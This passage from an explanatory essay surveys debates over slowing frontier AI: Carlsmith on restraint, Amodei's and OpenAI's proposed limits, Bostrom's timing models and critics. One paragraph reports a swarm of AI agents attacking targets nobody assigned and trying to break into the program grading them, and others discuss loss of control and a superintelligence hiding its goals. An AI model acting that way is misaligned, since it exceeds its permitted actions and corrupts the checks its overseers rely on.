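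When the rival is rushing anyway, building powerful AI first is safer and more attractive. When the rival holds back, the choice depends on how bad a future led by the rival would be. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a future led by one's own country is worth 1, a future led by the rival is worth $v$, and mutual restraint leads to something halfway between the last two. Rushing is then worth $0.5$, and holding back is worth $0.9 \times (1+v)/2$. Holding back is better whenever $v$ is above $1/9$, so a government would prefer to race alone only if it thought a future led by its rival was nearly as bad as extinction. But as Carlsmith says, a government that does not believe in the risk will rush whatever the others do, and his percentages are only an illustration.

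He is more hopeful about restraint within a single country than between countries, since governments exist partly to solve problems of this kind, but he is still fairly pessimistic about it. He would make it illegal for a company to take a dangerous next step until a neutral third party had certified that it met clear standards, with safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight.

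Restraint between rival countries is much harder. Inspectors can look for chips and data centres, but research on better algorithms leaves few traces. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leader stopped, a rogue developer with a tenth of its computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress on algorithms would probably slow during a pause because researchers would have less computing power for experiments, though AI that does research could speed it up again. Carlsmith concludes that controls on computing power could hold for a few years, and perhaps a fair bit longer, but he doubts that they could hold for decades.

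An international body would also struggle to approve the next step, because it would need to see the leading country's most sensitive methods, and some of its staff might pass them to a rival. Governments could avoid this by merging their projects or letting one country enforce the rules, but that would concentrate power, one of Carlsmith's main worries. The surveillance needed to rule out every secret project would be frightening too. He also fears that democracies might give up their lead to authoritarian states, and that a badly designed slowdown might cause a political backlash without making anyone safer.

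Carlsmith still thinks restraint is worth serious effort, but he disagrees with those who would drop technical alignment work and campaign only for a ban. He accepts that the available kinds of restraint could come to do more harm than good even while a significant risk of misalignment remains. His argument is much stronger for a few years of restraint than for a few decades.

### Why Amodei changed his mind about speed

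Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, so he has a stake in the rules he recommends. In June 2026 he called for mandatory testing of advanced models for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By September he had gone further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly.

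He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when people first called for one, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, by contrast, can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong and how to prevent it. He believes that if a slowdown gave researchers even one or two more years before models reached critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk. His argument directly challenges the idea of finishing the safety work first, since in his view much of that work could not have begun without more capable models.

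Two developments persuaded Amodei, one of which was recursive self-improvement. He says that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. A finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives this some outside support. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* relays a TechCrunch report that METR found capability progress at Anthropic had almost doubled over the previous year, mostly through the company's use of its own AI. Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons, so outsiders cannot easily check the finding.

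The other was an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. The agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack, and they tried to break into the program grading their performance. Amodei concedes that the attack hurt no one and did little economic damage. But he fears that in six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

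Amodei's September plan had three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order. Frontier companies would give outside evaluators continuing access to their work. Democratic countries and their companies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance. Amodei stressed that none of this meant halting model training.

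### "Infeasible and undesirable"

In November, Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* why he still opposes a pause. He wrote that it would be "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

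The fear of authoritarian states is an argument only against a unilateral pause. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the essay in December 2026, wants Amodei to say whether he would welcome an indefinite pause by all the relevant parties. If he would not, his case rests on the benefits of AI and on his confidence that it can be safe. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of that confidence in the essay, and no reason to expect that Amodei would notice if he were wrong.

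Amodei rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they hold it back when something seems wrong. He infers that good choices can make the risk very small. Choices clearly affect the risk, but it does not follow that any available choice makes it small. Yudkowsky and Soares could agree that carelessness increases the risk and still think that even the most careful company would fail.

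### The race to the top

Amodei's strategy for Anthropic follows from this outlook. He argues that if a company shows that responsible practices are possible and rewarding, its competitors will copy them, and the risk from the whole industry will fall. He calls this a "race to the top" and distinguishes it from hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei gives an example from recruiting. Many people joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few people have done so. The mechanism is plausible, and Mowshowitz rather likes it, though he suspects that some candidates praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in. The example is also an anecdote from someone with a stake in the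 conclusion. It suggests that rivals will copy practices that attract staff, but it is less clear that they will copy burdensome ones, such as waiting several months to use a new model.

### Five principles for a law

Amodei's November essay proposes that Congress should regulate frontier companies according to five principles. In the summary by Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, they work roughly as follows:

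1. Risk assessment requirements. Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, as well as before release. They would also have to report serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a model's training or internal use, as well as its release, if the risk were unacceptable.
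3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Amodei takes the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside the bank's own staff.
4. A speed limit on self-improvement. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to develop later frontier models, at first for 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
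5. Pacing the frontier. A qualified agency would set thresholds of capability, and would block the training or deployment of models that crossed them without matching improvements in safety.

The rules cover internal use because a company can have a model write its software and run its experiments for months before releasing the model to customers. A law that covered only releases would miss the period when the model helps build its successor.

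Amodei compares the speed limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. To see why a fixed wait could matter, take the earlier example in which the first round of self-improvement lasts twelve months and each later round takes half as long as the one before. Without a wait, eight rounds take just under two years, and so do eighty. With a three-month wait after every round, eight rounds take just under four years and eighty take about twenty-two. The wait prevents the explosion because no round can be shorter than three months. This works only if the new model drives progress. The company could keep using its older models for the same research during the wait, and if they were good enough, the wait would achieve little.

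Pacing the frontier is close to safety-first development, because above a threshold nobody could train a more capable model until the safeguards existed. Development would continue by default below the threshold. How strict the policy is therefore depends on where the agency sets the thresholds, and Amodei proposes no figures. He prefers this method to a cap on computing power, and suggests that CAISSI, the AI safety body within the American standards agency NIST, set the thresholds.

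He says self-regulation is not enough, because one company that failed to comply could endanger the public. He wants a federal law that sets a minimum and lets states go further, and he says obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm caused by its carelessness. To preserve the lead over China, he would combine the rules with controls on chip exports and limits on remote access to data centres.

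### What 1,386 employees asked for

Workers at the frontier companies had raised the issue before Amodei's essays. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement warning that capability could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. Its only request is for the American government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would allow people to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

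The statement says that society may need the option to buy time, that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the means of slowing everyone down do not yet exist. It calls for someone to build those means, or "the brakes" in Carlsmith's terms. It does not ask for a pause, a limit or a date, and it leaves open when anyone should use the brakes.

The request is modest, which helps to explain why people from competing companies signed it. They include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, commented that the effort has to be international and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman, of Thinking Machines, wants developers to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government gets involved. The signatures show that some people inside the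 industry worry about speed, though not how many of their colleagues disagree.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI moved in the same direction that autumn. It followed Anthropic in promising to admit embedded evaluators, as Mowshowitz recounts, and in September it temporarily paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* appeared on 22 November. In it, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a common measure for deciding when companies should stop and check.

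Pachocki's measure, perplexity, records how well a model predicts text. Models process text in small units called tokens. If a model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes next at position $i$, the logarithm of its perplexity over $N$ tokens is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i .$$

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would score zero, so lower scores are better. On OpenAI's main set of test data, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could reason productively in written steps. Models that scored below 0.8 had powerful new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics.

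Nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, and says OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. This is the best argument for a limit based on a general measure, because a test for a specific danger, such as biological weapons, cannot detect one that nobody has thought of. Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He thinks AI could bring a surge of fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027, and he doubts monitoring would keep up.

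Perplexity has serious weaknesses, several of which Pachocki admits in the post, as Mint's *Explained* sets out. Companies test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Reasoning in written steps makes a model far more capable without improving its score, so a company could respect the limit and still raise capability a great deal. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's figures, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes perplexity as one good candidate among the better measures the field needs. Pachocki would combine it with other measurements.

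On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. They propose that companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The test for the first threshold would be monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing. They would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it, and they go beyond Amodei's principles by also calling for evolving limits on how intelligent it becomes relative to people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

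They leave open who would enforce any of this and what governments would do. Amodei would give an agency the power to block a model, while Altman and Brockman write about shared standards among developers. They present such standards partly as protection for companies that take more care than their competitors, which serves a commercial interest as well as a public one.

### Does a careful leader speed up the race?

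Amodei admits that his strategy of staying ahead gives a company more influence over its rivals but also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz thinks this admission seriously weakens Amodei's argument. When Anthropic races towards superintelligence to set the standards, it induces its rivals to race too. Any good practices they copy don't make up for this if even the best company's standards are woefully inadequate, as he believes. Amodei also says that the race to the top works to some extent even for a company that is not in front, so it is unclear why Anthropic has to lead.

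Amodei answers that a company has less influence when it is behind, and that the total risk would be higher if Anthropic did not exist. Carlsmith's essay offers him some support, because when a company drops out, the danger from its competitors remains. But Carlsmith also notes that a company outside the race could put more of its resources into safety research that everyone can use. Nobody can settle the matter by observation, because that would require seeing how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic. The objection would be much weaker if Amodei's principles became law, since a rule that binds every frontier company does not depend on who is ahead.

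### Are the standards too low?

Anthropic has begun to limit its own pace. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research on making future models more capable. Häggström compares the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had read Amodei's September essay as an offer to slow down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) writes that after seeing the 14-day limit, he thinks 85 would have been more accurate, and that in his view the driver has to stop.

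Häggström supposes that runaway self-improvement might take six more generations of Claude to become dangerous. Waiting 14 days in each generation would add 84 days. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for the law would add 12 to 18 months, which just reaches the year or two he hopes to gain. Both totals are upper limits, because older models could continue the research during each wait. So the complaint is justified against Anthropic's own measure, which Amodei calls an experiment and a small first step, but it is weaker against the proposed law.

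The driving metaphor also leaves out Amodei's main concerns, because it has only one car and the driver learns nothing about the canyon by going on. Stopping alone looks less attractive if other developers would carry on regardless, or if researchers really do learn how to make AI safe from newer models.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Mowshowitz, whose concern is more practical, supports risk reports, tests and evaluators but expects that a company determined to satisfy the letter of the law could write a report that reveals little. He also says companies have not given embedded evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. Regulators with the power to block a model could therefore lack the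 information they need to decide whether to block it.

### Who gains from the rules

Critics on the opposite side accuse Amodei of writing rules that protect his own company. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that established companies can afford many lawyers, and will write the rules and then shut others out. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) also quotes him complaining that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Hot Air's opinion column *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) alleges that the outside evaluators belong to the same movement as Anthropic and depend on its money.

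Investors did not seem to regard the proposals as a threat. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that shares in Anthropic, which had only just gone public, rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the November essay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and the company's lobbying matters more. Diario TI reports two criticisms of that lobbying from TechCrunch. First, Charlie Bullock, of the legal organisation LawAI, says that Anthropic lobbies for minimal oversight whatever its chief executive writes. Second, an Anthropic draft bill that came to light in October would have overridden state laws, which the essay says a federal law should mostly leave alone.

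Amodei replies that the rules he supports apply "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". Whether they do depends on how the law defines those companies. A critic quoted by Hot Air says that Anthropic's sample legislation covers any model trained with at least $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, whereas the laws of California and New York start at $10^{26}$ and today's frontier models take about $10^{27}$. If the critic is right, the rules would reach companies using a hundredth of the leaders' computing power.

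There is also a safety argument for a low threshold. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Carlsmith cites, in about four and a half years a developer could match today's frontier with a hundredth of the computing power. Lawmakers could reconcile the two concerns by starting with a high threshold and lowering it as algorithms improved. On the regulator's power, Carlsmith points out that the American aviation authority certifies aircraft without building any, and that more than one company still makes them. Amodei would allow the evaluators to come directly from the government, which would answer part of Hot Air's charge. His stake in the outcome does not refute his arguments, but it is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to choose the threshold and pay the evaluators.

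## The case for speed

Some people think AI's benefits are so large that waiting is the more dangerous choice. They can accept that AI might kill everyone and still want it soon, because people are dying in the meantime. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives the most developed argument of this kind. It shocked some readers who knew Bostrom mainly for his warnings about existential risk.

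### Surgery instead of roulette

Bostrom compares developing AI to having heart surgery, whereas critics often compare it to playing Russian roulette, which no sensible person does because refusing carries no risk. A patient with advanced coronary disease can expect to live for several more months, with a small but growing risk of dying each day. Bypass surgery might kill her on the operating table, but if it works she gains many years in better health. She could die with or without the operation, so she has to ask how dangerous it is, how much better her life would be afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon will be available soon.

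In this comparison, the disease is ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He expects an aligned superintelligence to find cures for all diseases and treatments that reverse ageing. If he is right, each year of delay could mean tens of millions of preventable deaths.

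He takes what philosophers call a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people now alive, so the loss of all future generations does not matter in itself. He also leaves out considerations that most educated people would find outlandish, such as whether we live in a simulation. He explains in a note introducing the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had also meant to analyse the timing that would minimise existential risk, but put it off to keep the paper from growing, and might never do it.

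### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average, which he gets by subtracting the median age from life expectancy at birth and rounding. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, people would live for another $1/0.0007$, or roughly 1,400, years on average. Suppose a launch has a probability $x$ of killing everyone at once. It raises life expectancy if

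$$(1-x)\cdot 1400 > 40, \quad\text{so}\quad x < 1-\frac{40}{1400} \approx 97\%.$$

The limit is so high because superintelligence is assumed to make remaining life expectancy 35 times as long. If it raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be $1-40/60$, or 33 per cent.

The general test also allows for how good life is. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and $m_1$ the rate after a successful launch, and let $q_0$ and $q_1$ be the quality of a year of life in each case. At a constant death rate $m$, people live for $1/m$ more years on average, so the launch is worthwhile if $(1-x)\,q_1/m_1 > q_0/m_0$, which gives

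$$x < 1-\frac{q_0\,m_1}{q_1\,m_0}.$$

If life after the launch were twice as good as it is now, the limits would rise to 98.6 per cent for the 1,400-year case and 66.7 per cent for the 60-year case.

The test omits the option of waiting for a safer launch. It considers only the average person, so a 50 per cent chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of half the population, although humanity could recover from the second. Its only bad outcome is immediate death, so it omits a civilisational collapse with survivors and a tyranny that makes people wish they were dead. In online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said that the test shows only that life expectancy would rise, given its assumptions, and is not meant to show that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable.

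### How long to wait for safer AI

Bostrom's next model lets people wait while researchers make the launch safer. If the risk starts at $p_0$ and falls by a constant fraction each year, it is $p=p_0e^{-rt}$ after $t$ years, where $r$ measures the speed of safety progress. Someone alive today can then expect to live for

$$E(t)=\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0t}\,(1-p)\,\frac{1}{m_1}$$

more years. The first term is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The second is her chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative of $E(t)$ to zero gives the best moment to launch:

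$$r\,p = m_0(1-p)-m_1.$$

The left side is the yearly fall in risk from further safety work. The right side is the yearly chance of dying before a launch that would have succeeded, minus a small allowance for the extra year of ordinary life. People should wait while the left side is larger, until the risk has fallen to $(m_0-m_1)/(m_0+r)$.

The waits below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the last column follows from the formula.

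| Yearly fall in risk | Wait if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% | Launch once risk is down to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. If safety work removes 90 per cent of the risk each year, a short wait removes most of it. If it removes only 1 per cent, a year's wait lowers a 50 per cent risk by just half a percentage point, while 2.5 per cent of people die in the model, and a launch would have saved half of them. Launching at once is therefore the better choice in the model, even with a 50 per cent risk of extinction. Waits are longer when progress is slow but still fast enough to justify a delay,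 as in the 10 per cent row.

Bostrom emphasises that most of the waits are short. But the last column shows that with safety progress of 10 per cent a year, people who started from a higher risk would stop waiting when there was still almost a one-in-five chance that everyone would die.

The model's constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year is also too high at first. It implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the actual 62 million. An average of 40 more years of life is reasonable, but many people now alive are young, so most of those deaths come later. At today's actual death rate of about 0.8 per cent, the same rule would mean waiting until the risk fell to about 6 per cent instead of 19. People's death rate would rise as they aged, so if the risk started at 50 per cent, the best wait would be somewhere between 9.4 and 20 years. The basic argument still holds,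 but considerably fewer people would die during the wait than the model suggests.

### Impatience and caution

Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. Bostrom represents this with a yearly discount rate $\rho$, so that a remaining life expectancy of $1/m$ years is worth only $1/(m+\rho)$. At a rate of 3 per cent, the 1,400 years shrink to about 33 and the 40 years to about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, and the limit in the now-or-never test drops from 97 per cent to 44 per cent. The paper's most striking number therefore depends on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year.

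He then also assumes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good, and that people are risk-averse, meaning that each extra year adds less value the longer a life already is. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them on the spot. Bostrom values a life of $x$ discounted, quality-adjusted years in proportion to $x^{0.74}$, an exponent based on studies in health economics. Doubling a life then makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable, so a person would refuse the coin toss.

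| Assumptions | Risk 50%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 1% a year | Risk 80%, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 9.4 years | None | 14.3 years |
| 3% discount rate | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| Also, life twice as good | 6.7 years | None | 27.1 years |
| Also, risk aversion | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

The better life would be after the launch, the less time it makes sense to wait, but only up to a point, because people have to be alive to enjoy that life and safety work improves their chances. With a 3 per cent discount rate and a risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, even an infinitely good life after the launch would not justify launching immediately if the risk were above 34 per cent. Discounting usually lengthens the wait, but it can shorten it if life after the launch would be far better than life now, because an impatient person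 wants the better life to begin sooner.

Bostrom concludes that discounting rarely produces very long delays unless the rate is high. That is true when safety progress is fairly quick, but if the risk is at least 50 per cent and falls by no more than 1 per cent a year, a 3 per cent discount rate produces waits of 29 years or more, and if the risk does not fall at all, the best choice in the model is never to launch. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that the risk is extremely high and that researchers are making little progress on it. Given their beliefs, this version of the model supports something close to the ban they want.

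### Swift to harbour, slow to berth

Safety progress is unlikely to be constant, so Bostrom builds a model with two phases. The first lasts until superintelligence is technically ready to deploy, and the second is a deliberate pause before wide deployment. During the first phase, researchers can study only weaker systems, and he assumes they make moderate progress. Once superintelligence exists, they can examine it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their research. He therefore assumes very rapid progress for some weeks or months and fast progress for about another year. After that, progress returns to roughly its first-phase speed for several years and then becomes very slow.

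Suppose the risk is 20 per cent when the system is ready and halves during the first year of the pause. That year lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, far more than the roughly 2 per cent of people who would die waiting for a successful launch. If safety work then removed only 5 per cent of the remaining risk each year, a second year would lower it by half a point while about as many people died, so it would be best to launch after one year. In Bostrom's own scenarios, the best pause is often a few months or a few years.

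When he also lets people shorten the first phase, speeding it up is best in many scenarios, partly because the period of rapid safety progress then starts sooner. He summarises the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For a system that would otherwise be ready after five years, one result puts the best launch at 1.3 years.

Developers could decide during the pause how long it should last. In a further version of the model, the true risk when the system is ready is unknown and could be anything from 1 to 99 per cent. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut its risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30 per cent risk has a 30 per cent chance of failing. Such tests can expose a terrible system but cannot reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. They still help because developers can launch early after repeated passes and keep working after failures.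 Bostrom points out that this works only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

The advice depends heavily on the burst of safety progress, which he assumes but does not measure. Amodei's claim that current models teach researchers far more than those of 2023 gives the assumption some support. But if a misaligned superintelligence hid its goals, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, having it available to study might help very little and would be dangerous. Developers would also have to stop just when rivals gave them the most reason to continue. Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, says in his newsletter *Import AI 445* that critics might compare the plan to catching a falling knife, which a person can grab too early and get hurt, or too late and miss.

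Better medicine could change the timing too. Bostrom gives the example of people becoming confident that, even without superintelligence, the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch, since most people now alive could expect to see it. He considers such a breakthrough more plausible if superintelligence is several decades away, but he does not estimate how likely it is. A medical route to longer life would greatly weaken the case for speed, because it would save many of the same people without the risk of extinction. But systems just short of superintelligence might help people make biological weapons or start wars, and a higher death rate would make waiting worse.

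### The old, the sick and the poor

People would choose different launch dates. A healthy 20-year-old can wait a decade with little risk of dying first, but many 85-year-olds cannot. People whose lives are miserable also have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it works. Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worst-off, as many theories of social policy do, favours launching sooner than his other models suggest.

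Someone could reply that dying at 85 is much less bad than dying at 20, because the older person has already had a full life. This would favour a longer wait, since an early launch could deprive the young of years they would probably have had anyway. Bostrom thinks anyone who argues this is confusing age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value the life they have left, but not that they would risk everyone else's life to extend their own.

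### How a pause could do harm

A badly designed pause might fail to make AI safer and still delay the benefits. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse a later one that they needed. Governments might exempt national security, which would move AI work into military projects with less public oversight. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so AI would advance explosively once the pause ended, before people had learned to live with weaker systems.

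A temporary pause might also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Each time the launch date arrived, the people in charge might say "not today". This could happen even without indecision. If the decision always belonged to fairly young and healthy people, each generation would have its own good reasons to wait, while the old and sick kept dying.

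Bostrom does not estimate how likely these possibilities are. Some would result from a pause that is too weak, such as AI work moving underground, and others from one that is too strong, such as a worldwide police state. He admits that a failed campaign for a pause could still do some good, for example by attracting more money for safety research. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause by using up its lead on extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks any such lead is now only a few months, which may be too short for the pause his model recommends.

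### Growth as protection

AI's supporters can also argue, independently of longer lives, that superintelligence would protect against other dangers, such as war and engineered diseases. Bostrom makes this argument, as he did in 2002 when he argued for getting superintelligence early. He thinks the background level of existential risk will probably grow as other powerful technologies appear.

Accelerationists, who want AI and other technologies to advance faster, can also argue that economic growth itself makes humanity safer. Bostrom's paper summarises a version of this argument that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2020. As people become richer, they gain less from buying more things but still want to stay alive, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. Humanity may now be in a "time of perils", in which it can build weapons that threaten everyone but isn't yet rich enough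 to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth would shorten this period and could improve humanity's chances of long-term survival, even if it made the next few years more dangerous.

The argument works well for dangers that accumulate with time. If the world faces a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe every year, a dangerous period of 100 years carries a total risk of about 18 per cent, and halving its length reduces that to about 10 per cent. The argument is much weaker for dangers that come from taking a particular step. If building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk, reaching it in half the time does not make it any safer and may leave less time to prepare. In economists' models that weigh the two kinds of danger against each other, the result depends on how large each one is. Anyone who accepts growth as an argument for faster AI has to believe that the dangers AI would remove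 are larger than the danger it would add by arriving sooner.

### Consent, posterity and what people want

Häggström calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances and criticises both Bostrom and Amodei for supporting it. His first objection in *Full speed ahead!* is that Bostrom says nothing about collective consent, which Häggström now says should come from at least a solid majority of the world's population. The comparison with surgery makes this omission more obvious, because a surgeon normally needs the patient's consent.

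Someone who favours speed could answer that delay is also imposed on some people without their consent. A majority that voted to wait would be deciding for a dying person who would gladly take the risk. But if humanity waits, it can vote again in five years, whereas it cannot reverse its own extinction.

Häggström also doubts that people want what the model assumes. He expects that an average person, asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 she would accept in return for living to 1,000, would dismiss the whole idea, even at 1 per cent. He offers no survey to support this guess. If he is right, supporters of an early launch could still say that people misunderstand their own interests, but they would be gambling with everyone's lives based on a paternalistic judgement.

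His other main complaint is that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whom Häggström and many others care about. Bostrom explicitly considers only people now alive, and Häggström thinks this works as a "deniability clause". If anyone objects to a reckless conclusion, Bostrom can say that he was only calculating what follows from one moral view. The paper says that its models do not support any particular policy on their own, but it also offers practical advice and calls surgery the appropriate analogy.

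Bostrom replied to several critics who raised similar points online. He said that he does not consider the person-affecting view correct all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view, like one group of members in a "moral parliament". He added that his earlier papers had worked out what follows from caring about all future people, and that voters and governments give very little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. He also said that while one person may want a delay for her grandchildren's sake, someone else may want an earlier launch for her parents' sake.

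These are fair reasons to study the view, but they do not answer the objection about consent. Someone can also care less about future people and still care whether there are any. In the now-or-never test, suppose that a woman values the continuation of humanity ten times as much as the rest of her own life, and that humanity would certainly survive without superintelligence. Without discounting, the highest risk she should accept falls from 97 per cent to 76 per cent. If she discounts her own future years at 3 per cent, it falls from 44 per cent to about 7 per cent. She would accept a higher risk if she thought that humanity might destroy itself even without AI.

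## The case for treating AI as a normal technology

Some people expect AI to change societies over decades, as electricity did. They think a takeover by machines is the wrong thing to plan for, and they worry mainly about what people will do with AI. They differ from both the people who want superintelligence soon and the people who want to ban it, who agree that it would determine humanity's future.

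Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, named this view in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. A normal technology in their sense can still have large effects. Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that he expects a transformation perhaps on the scale of the industrial revolutions, but not within a year or two. He and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that this alone would give AI the power to bring civilisation down.

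### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four stages, each with its own speed limits. The examples below come from Narayanan's slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods | Large language models | The cost of computing power, and a habit of crowding around popular ideas |
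| Innovation | Companies turn methods into products | An AI code editor | Costly errors, and working knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Adoption | People begin to use the products | Individuals making simple apps | The time it takes to learn and to change habits |
| Diffusion | Organisations and institutions adapt | Extreme personalisation of software | Workplaces, training and laws that have to change too |

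Electricity shows how long the last stage can take. It did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained much from it only after they had rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they organised, hired and trained workers.

Product development can be slow as well. The program AlphaZero practised board games against itself and within a few hours could play them better than any human. Self-driving cars improved through similar practice and correction, but this took over two decades because a car that makes mistakes on a real road can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to advance at the slower pace wherever errors have serious consequences and nobody can simulate the task well. They therefore put little weight on test scores. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the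 bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, and a lawyer's most valuable work involves judgements that are hard to grade.

"AI as Normal Technology" also disputes that people have taken up AI unusually fast. About 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20 per cent. But computers were far more expensive than chatbots, which can be free, and the 40 per cent includes people who ask a chatbot only one question a week.

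### Keeping capability from becoming power

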